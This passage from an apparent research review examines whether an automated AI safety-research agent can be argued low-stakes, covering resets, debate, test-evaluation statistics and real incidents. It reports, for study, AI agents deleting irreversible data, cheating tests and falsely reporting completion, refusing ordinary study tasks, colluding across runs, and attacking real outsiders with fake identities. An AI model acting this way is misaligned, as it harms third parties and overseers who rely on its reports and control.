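Real examples of one-step paths to disaster are not hard to find. Rahman and colleagues' agents took 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and 75% of them were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run still counted as a success. A simple search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a developer who relied on that search would miss most one-step paths.

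Z is related to the stake bound h from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*. The losses from individual decisions add up to the total regret, so m wrong actions can lose at most mh. It follows that

Z ≥ (smallest unacceptable loss) / h.

If a loss of 1,000,000 units is unacceptable and the most one action can lose, h, is 100,000, then the number of wrong actions a disaster takes, Z, is at least 1,000,000/h = 10. Z can be larger than this formula shows. Suppose the agent has to switch off a log before it can falsify a measurement, and the false measurement alone can then lose 1,000,000 units. The formula gives only Z ≥ 1, but the disaster takes two wrong actions. A developer can therefore sometimes make the counting argument where Christiano's bound would be useless, as long as the agent must take every step.

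### Making a disaster take more steps

The design of a deployment can raise Z, lower h, or both. If people can reverse an action, it does lasting harm only when they also fail to reverse it in time. But restoring a backup often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring a backup also doesn't undo outside effects, and in some current systems a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made.

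Fast retraining gives an agent less time to repeat a mistake. If judges catch a wrong action and retraining corrects it within an hour, the agent can take about 167 more actions in the meantime. This can interrupt a ten-step path to disaster when the judges notice an early step. But a schemer would take only steps that the judges approve, and retraining would not correct those.

Limits on what leaves the datacentre are more dependable, because they work whether or not anyone recognises an error. A rule that only plain text may leave would block most ways of smuggling out a working program. Such limits also reduce the number of actions that could contribute to a disaster. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent, one renaming an account and the other sending a message to the wrong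 person. If fewer than Z of a run's actions can affect what leaves the datacentre, that run cannot cause a disaster, however many errors it contains. A research paper is a difficult case, because hundreds of actions may affect its conclusions.

Resets stop errors from building up across runs. At two errors per run, the agent would make ten in about five runs, or less than two days at 1,000 runs a year. If errors from different runs could combine to cause a disaster, the relevant number would be the yearly total of 2,000 rather than the total for a single run.

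### When the agent improves

Buhl and colleagues raise four objections to their own argument, one of which is that continued training may make the agent more capable and able to do harm in fewer steps. If Z fell from 10 to 5, independent errors would produce about 53 dangerous runs a year instead of about one every 20 years.

The sketch does not specifically address this, beyond assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman. Developers could re-estimate Z after every update, but they would have little time for threat modelling if the system retrained every few hours. They could also stop training, which would keep the agent's abilities roughly fixed. But claim 3 relies on continued training to keep the error rate below ε, even though that training weakens claim 4. A workable compromise might be to keep correcting the agent's behaviour, test regularly for new abilities, and halt the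 deployment when one appears.

How long this could work depends on how quickly AI improves. When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one reader doubted that AI would stay for long in the period when it is capable enough to help but not yet radically superhuman. If that period is short, an estimate of Z may be out of date almost as soon as the company has made it.

### Misleading papers without false statements

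Another objection is the slow harm described earlier, in which many papers mislead people without a single false statement. The counting argument does not cover this harm, because a true but misleading sentence is not an error. It adds nothing to ε and does not count towards Z.

Buhl and colleagues answer that resets give the agent fewer opportunities to coordinate, and that developers could add measures against suspicious correlations between papers. Resets are a weak defence here because, if every copy of the agent tends to play down the same safety measure, each can do so in its own paper without knowing about the others.

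A follow-up proposal, *Unexploitable search*, addresses the problem directly. Many research questions have several good answers, and a misaligned system could always choose the one that serves its hidden objective. The proposal is to train it in a game that makes such choices unpredictable:

1. An inspector secretly picks a property of answers to treat as bad, such as recommending against a certain test.
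2. A writer, who does not know the property, answers the question.
3. If the answer lacks the property, the writer wins.
4. If the answer has the property, the inspector wins by producing another answer that scores about as well without it.

A writer that always favours the same kind of answer is easy to beat, so a writer with unlimited computing power does best by choosing at random among all the high-scoring answers. If every bad answer has a good one close to it that scores about as well, at least half of the writer's answers will be good.

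Half of the agent's 1,000 papers a year could still be misleading, but they would be less likely to mislead in the same direction. If all 500 understated the value of a safety measure by one point, the total error would be 500 points. If each was equally likely to understate or overstate it by one point, most of the errors would cancel out and the total would typically be about 22 points.

One commenter argued that the inspector could treat honesty as the bad property, which would push an honest writer into giving some dishonest answers. A co-author of the proposal replied that most properties an inspector could pick have nothing to do with safety, so an honest writer would have little reason to change. The co-author also doubted that the game could prevent every hidden flaw in code, and said that confidence in any such method would need experiments. The proposal contains none, so for now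 it suggests how to meet the objection but is not evidence that a developer has met it.

### Coordination between runs

The calculation for a single run works only if separate runs cannot combine their errors. Buhl and colleagues rely on resets to prevent this, but acknowledge two ways around them. The agent might interfere with the resetting mechanism, or the runs might coordinate without communicating, because they are copies of the same system and each can work out what the others would do. For instance, every copy might falsify results about the same safety test and no others.

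A developer can make interference harder by controlling the reset from outside the datacentre. Coordination without communication is harder to prevent, because there is no message to block. The developer might also create a channel between runs itself, since it would probably want later runs to build on earlier papers, and a paper can carry hidden information in its wording or in the layout of its code.

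Errors can line up in this way even if no agent schemes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI-written papers come from the same model, with the same training data and often the same assumptions, while their human reviewers share biases. Ten papers might all support the claim that a new model is safe and depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two appear related, so a developer who compared them in pairs could miss the connection.

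Isolation also limits what the judges see. If each debate covers only one action or one run, they may approve every step of a plan that would look alarming as a whole. The developer therefore has to keep runs hidden from one another but let reviewers see them together.

The debaters might also coordinate. If they agreed to overlook the same flaws, the error rate could rise far above ε without any sign of it in the debates. In the forum discussion, Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, answered that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward, so evidence that no debater is giving up much reward would also be evidence against collusion. Buhl said the sketch does little to address collusion between debaters and the judge model, but thought a judge model might not be capable enough to collude.

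This answer depends on exploration guarantees that nobody yet knows how to provide. Another reader argued that the sketch had moved most of the difficulty into those guarantees. A complete guarantee would have to show that the AI reveals anything it knows that people could check, and this reader thought that was not obviously easier than aligning the AI. If so, the developer does not know ε and cannot calculate the expected number of errors.

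### When people do not follow the procedure

The calculation assumes that the company follows the safety case. Staff under pressure might skip a reset, allow a network connection for one urgent experiment, or act on a paper before the checks are complete. Any of these could reduce Z to 1. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification, which would discourage lasting changes to the procedure. But if an inspector came every three months, about 250 runs would take place between visits, and a single departure from the procedure in one of them might be enough to allow a disaster. Automatic controls that staff cannot override would protect the company better than inspections.

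The agent could also cause the departure. According to a footnote in the sketch, the agent might disable its own retraining, and a reader on the forum expected that the AI systems would eventually persuade someone to let them out. Buhl agreed that claim 4 was "the weakest part" of the sketch and that it put too little emphasis on the chance that the set-up would not hold. Buhl called the claim a stop-gap and said the team had spent less time on it because they hoped to extend the argument to high-stakes settings.

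Buhl nevertheless expected a period in which control measures (safeguards that should work even against an AI trying to defeat them) could deal with persuasion and tampering well enough. Debate would then be left to catch subtler sabotage. On that view, the developer would need separate evidence that the control measures work, since a low error rate in debate training doesn't show that they do.

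## Whether real deployments, including automated safety research, are low-stakes

Safety research in a sealed datacentre is one of the best settings for a low-stakes argument. The research agent produces only papers, and checkers and people examine each one before anyone acts on it. A wrong paper usually wastes a week, and the next experiment has a fair chance of exposing the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation that fits this description. Agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour. People set the research directions, judge whether results hold outside the experiments, and decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough to rely on. A company could discard much of what its agents produced at this stage and still gain from using them.

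The history of science gives some further reason for optimism. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence. They eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Such a long mistake was tolerable because believing in the aether did little harm.

### When research decides what to deploy

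A mistake is far more serious when the company uses the research to decide whether to deploy a stronger system. Bowkis and colleagues say such a decision rests on an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. To justify deployment, the estimate has to be both well calibrated and low. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or a single expert's judgement. Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the four people who make this argument, had also written the 2025 sketch.

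Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. The researchers assume for the sake of argument that no agent sabotages the work, but they worry that the company could still end up with a convincing assessment that is wrong.

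The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. People are good at telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though that has no precise test either. They find it much harder to judge what an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model implies about a large one. Work that looks more clear-cut also involves such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results, and the people who assemble the assessment depend on those choices.

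Models already make many mistakes on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but that could change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

### Ten papers and one assumption

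In the earlier example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers that find a new model safe all depend on one theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how far this could mislead a company. Let the probability of scheming before any research be 20%. If the model is not scheming, every paper comes out favourable. If it is scheming, each paper still has a one in two chance of coming out favourable. A company that treats ten favourable papers as independent would calculate the probability of scheming as

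0.2 × (1/2)^10 / [0.2 × (1/2)^10 + 0.8] ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten papers would then come out favourable whatever the model was like. The probability of scheming becomes

0.2 × [0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1] / (0.2 × [0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1] + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%,

which is about 100 times higher. Another ninety favourable papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%.

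Each paper could be right within its stated uncertainty, so the error rate among the papers could be zero. The mistake would be in how somebody combined them.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more correlation among AI-written papers than among human-written ones, although human researchers share assumptions too. Agents that learn from the same reward model inherit its biases. If agents invent the metrics that later research is meant to improve, a flaw in one metric affects every result that depends on it. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, so reviewers have less time for each paper and more connections between papers to miss. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

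A company could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to select a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection. It could also use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how the uncertainties in different pieces of evidence depend on one another. The network would only include dependencies that somebody had noticed, and the shared theory is most dangerous when nobody has noticed that the evidence depends on it.

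Current forms of debate don't solve the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most protocols combine subclaims in a simple way that doesn't suit probabilities with complicated correlations. Prover-estimator debate allows for correlated errors through its stability condition, but only by assuming the worst case. If each of the ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten could be wrong together, so stability cannot guarantee that the conclusion has less than a 10% chance of being wrong.

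The low-stakes claim is weaker for any research that decides what a company deploys. The company might think it would take ten wrong papers to make it release a dangerous model, and so set Z, the number of wrong actions needed to cause a disaster, at ten or more. But if the papers share a premise, one mistake could be enough. That mistake would be a critical action even if the agent never left its datacentre, because the company intends to use the agent's conclusions outside it. The same agent's work could remain low-stakes if the company used its papers only to choose further experiments.

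### Work that is unsafe to verify

Researchers usually discover that a conclusion is wrong by trying it out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes tasks that are "unsafe to verify", where the most direct check on the work could cause a catastrophe. Griffin wrote the note for colleagues at UK AISI, and Bowkis et al. draw on it.

Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if it fails, the patients may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to its effect on people.

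Developers who want AI systems to make money have many options between these extremes. They could reward a system for the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries greater financial and legal risk. Even at the last step, an irresponsible developer could probably learn something from several attempts. Alignment research may lack such intermediate steps, and nobody can retrain a misaligned superintelligence after its deployment has caused a catastrophe.

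Retraining on outcomes doesn't protect the developer in this kind of decision, because the outcome is known only after the loss. The developer has to rely on judges who assess the work beforehand, and is exposed to any mistakes those judges share.

How serious this is depends partly on how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a company can check its assessment of each model against the model's behavior while a mistake would still be survivable. One reader of Griffin's note was encouraged that AI progress had so far been rapid but continuous. However, a long series of correct assessments would be weak evidence about the first model that could both cause a catastrophe and hide its intentions, because no earlier model could have done both.

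Agents can also practise safely. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving them research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results. This would give direct feedback on the agents' research judgement, but the developer would still have to assume that good judgement on solved problems carries over to judging whether a new model is safe.

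### Research with a safe test

Some safety research does have safe feedback, and AI agents are already good at it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten well-studied faults to correct in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). All ten already had benchmarks, so nobody had to judge whether a fix looked convincing.

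Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

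(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, a model that improved from 60% to 90% would have achieved 75% of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The scoring therefore prevented good results on some benchmarks from hiding a complete failure on another. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one benchmark for each fault from them entirely.

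For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also improved behaviour in almost all of the open-ended conversations that Chen and colleagues used to provoke each fault.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

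Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. This work was low-stakes because an undetected case would have led the researchers to overrate a training method for a small experimental model, a mistake they could have discovered later by testing the method again.

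The stakes would rise if a company used such methods to prepare a model for release. In an early study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model's alignment scores came close to those of the released model. They caution that the scores cover only the ten faults and do not show that the model is aligned overall. A company that released a model because of these scores would have to judge, without a benchmark, what the existing benchmarks had missed.

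Chen and colleagues accept the distinction that Bowkis and colleagues draw, and chose their task partly because it is comparatively safe to automate. The remaining disagreement is about how much progress on measurable faults helps with the parts of alignment that nobody can measure. Their results are good evidence for using agents on well-defined faults, but much weaker evidence for letting agents assess whether the next model is safe.

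### Looking for sabotage

An agent that deliberately sabotaged its research would be more dangerous than one that made honest mistakes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 for such sabotage: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. In each test, the model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and had an opportunity to do its job badly on purpose.

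Souly and colleagues varied four features of the scenarios:

- **The aim of the research.** Some projects tried to reduce a model's self-preservation or change its values, while others had ordinary aims such as better mathematics.
- **The task.** The assistant might generate training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system.
- **The model under study.** This could be the assistant itself or a different model.
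- **The assistant's independence.** It worked either alone or with a user.

Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed a false alarm, mostly because the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues therefore found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

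However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Sonnet even refused to format some text for the study itself because the research involved deception. A refusal is much less dangerous than a false result because people can see it. But these refusals were concentrated on certain subjects, such as research that would reduce a model's autonomy. When working alone, both models also often marked tasks as complete without attempting them. If all of a company's agents avoided the same subjects, the company would have the least evidence about those subjects, even though no agent had made a false claim about them.

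The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The simulation was fairly realistic. On ordinary tasks, the best model distinguished simulated sessions from real ones with only 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the work was unusually sensitive.

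Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if real work of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion. A harder problem is that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* notes. The results are some evidence that these models had no general tendency to sabotage safety research. They are much weaker evidence about a rare critical action, or about the more capable models that have appeared since.

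### A test that reached real people

The research agent's low-stakes position depends on its datacentre having no connection to the outside world. A test environment can be less isolated than its purpose suggests. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including ten in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

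Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

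The agents reached the internet without escaping from the test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also disabled the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models, but permissions that had seemed low-stakes with those models became dangerous with the next generation. By its own account, AISI did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

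The incident also shows how the counting argument for the research agent could fail. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were heavily clustered. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Resetting the machines after each run would not have removed those messages.

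AISI was also slow to notice the unsanctioned actions, which began on 25 July. Staff discovered them on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and then stopped every run within an hour. The research agent would take about 16,000 actions in three days, so a developer who assumed a latency of one hour would have badly underestimated how many actions it could take before anyone stopped it.

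In other cases, the developer did not know that its test was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them a real connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, and in those seven months the research agent would take more than a million actions.

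Developers cannot rely on an agent to recognise when the stakes are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

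These incidents show that a developer cannot establish that a deployment is low-stakes from its purpose or intended design. They do not show how often similar behavior would occur in ordinary use. The AISI exercise was unusually permissive, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. For claim 4 of the safety case, a developer would need evidence of what the agent could actually reach during each run.

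### When safety depends on limited ability

A deployment can also be low-stakes because the system isn't capable enough to cause a disaster. Limited ability is an important part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers use of the company's models by both its staff and its customers. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm undetected. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, much as the low-stakes argument does.

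Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low. They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring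 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text.

A model's limited ability is a sound reason to think that its current deployment is safe, but this reason weakens as models improve. A more capable agent may need fewer wrong actions to cause a disaster, and a developer who watched only the error rate would not see this change in risk.

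This may already be happening in AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public information than the October review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development. An agent that wanted to sabotage research convincingly would need to be good at both research and covert sabotage, which are different skills.

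A developer who relies on a model's limited ability therefore has to reassess that ability for each new model, and may increasingly use AI to help. Anthropic's risk report already includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment.

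## What testing can show about rare failures

An average error bound does not show how often the research agent fails on critical actions. A developer might try to measure that rate directly by testing the agent on many critical actions and counting the failures. If the agent never failed in these tests, the developer would still have to work out how high the true failure rate could be.

### Twelve thousand clean trials

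Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of critical actions and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials. For example, if none of 1,500 patients has a certain reaction, its rate is probably below 1 in 500.

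The company might want the chance of any failure on the agent's 40 critical actions a year to be below 1%. That requires

1 − (1 − p)^40 < 0.01, or p < 0.025%.

By the rule of three, the company needs about 12,000 trials with no failures (3/0.00025). If one trial failed, it would need about 19,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

The company would have to construct test cases for these trials, because it could not collect enough by sampling the agent's ordinary work. A random sample of 12,000 actions would probably contain no critical ones, and the agent would take 300 years to perform 12,000 critical actions at its normal pace. The test cases would also have to resemble the critical actions that the agent will face, since 12,000 variations on copying a number from a log would show little about how the agent chooses which experiments to report.

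A clean record also depends on how hard the testers looked. When a drug is reported to have caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. A trial that never measured liver function would report no liver damage.

### Lessons from life-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem when they had to show that aircraft computers met the aerospace target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, they derived

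chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. A tester would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of another billion.

After 12,000 clean trials of the research agent, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of a failure in its next 40 critical actions. About 4,000 clean trials would bring the chance down to 1%. That is fewer than 12,000 because the formula gives a best estimate, whereas the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit.

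Testing many copies of a system at once can still take too long to reveal a rare failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Testing is much faster for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can be run quickly in tests. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the average wait would be 16 days.

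The research agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer. It performs only 40 critical actions a year, its target of 0.025% per action is much less demanding, and it is easy to copy. If each trial took a full 12-hour run, 100 copies could complete 12,000 trials in 60 days. Starting each trial from a saved state just before the critical action would be much faster.

Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If an expert needed one working day to judge each trial, 12,000 trials would take more than 50 years of expert work.

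The company would also have to repeat the work whenever the agent changed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only another long period without failures can show otherwise. Claim 3 of the safety case relies on regular retraining, and each update produces an agent that has not passed the 12,000 trials. Earlier results are still relevant if the update is small, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how relevant.

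Testing and repair also remove common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70, so each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

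A tester who already had good reasons to trust a system would need fewer trials. But Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons have to be very strong to make up for a lack of testing. After only a thousand hours of testing, a tester can claim a 50% chance of a million hours without failure only if they believed roughly that before testing. A good record with similar systems gives only modest support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance of an eleventh success under their formula is 11/12, or 92%. The debate theorems don't offer stronger grounds, because a 0.1% average error rate is compatible with failure on all 40 critical actions.

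### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Plain sampling needs more trials to measure a failure rate as failures become rarer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that it takes about 10 million trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Researchers have therefore developed ways to learn about rare failures from fewer trials.

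One approach uses near misses to predict rare failures. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so it may refuse 9,999 times and then give a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer to a particular request its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a set of test requests, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

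Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log(−log Q(n)) increases linearly with log n. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks the exponent of Q(n), written as a power of ten, by the same proportion. Suppose Q(100) is 10^(−6) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4), so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method would predict about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000, and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

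To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

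If the company estimated that the research agent fails on 0.025% of critical actions and the true rate was ten times higher, at 0.25%, the yearly chance of a failure would be about 10% instead of 1%. The method also assumes that risk rises smoothly from the test cases to the worst cases in use. That is plausible for a model that makes occasional mistakes, but an agent with a hidden rule for when to fail might show no raised risk in any test case.

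### Sampling from an unsafe version

Another approach makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed request. They first create an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and shift its activity in the harmful direction as it writes. They then draw k responses from the unsafe version and calculate

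estimated risk = (1/k) × sum over responses x of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give response x, and h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each of them. Each harmful response then counts as 1/5,000, and the original model's estimated risk per response is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had instead drawn 500 responses from the original model, they would probably have seen no harmful ones.

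Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. The method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The ordinary samples also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%.

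These estimates apply only to the exact wording of the request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the risk from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one critical action would therefore be weak evidence about a similar action described in different words.

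*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies a similar correction to the choice of inputs. A program learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and gives them less weight in the final estimate. This showed that models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

The company would have to build a version of the research agent that sabotages research in the way the real agent might. The company would need examples of such sabotage and a judge able to recognise it. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge does not detect.

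### Splitting a rare event into stages

A one-in-a-million event is easier to study as six steps that each have a one in ten chance. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this idea to estimate how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next word. Their procedure works on the model's internal states:

1. Generate many states like those that random inputs produce, and score each by how close the target word is to being the model's choice.
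2. Set a threshold and discard the states that score below it.
3. Copy the remaining states and vary them slightly, rejecting any variation that falls below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target word is the model's choice, then multiply together the shares that passed each stage.

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on three very small models, with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Researchers had already measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method beat or roughly matched the best earlier one on all three models. When underestimates counted more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, and a developer making a safety case might prefer it for that reason. Parulekar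 and Liu caution that some of the internal states may not correspond to any real text, and they describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied stages to much larger models, including commercial ones, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. It turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), sends these to the model, and looks for responses that waste computing resources by being extremely long or repetitive.

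In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens. About 10% of the prompts produced more than 878 tokens. Among prompts that passed that mark, about 10% produced more than 1,719, and about 10% of those produced more than 8,118. About a third of the prompts in this last group reached 20,000. The estimate was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%.

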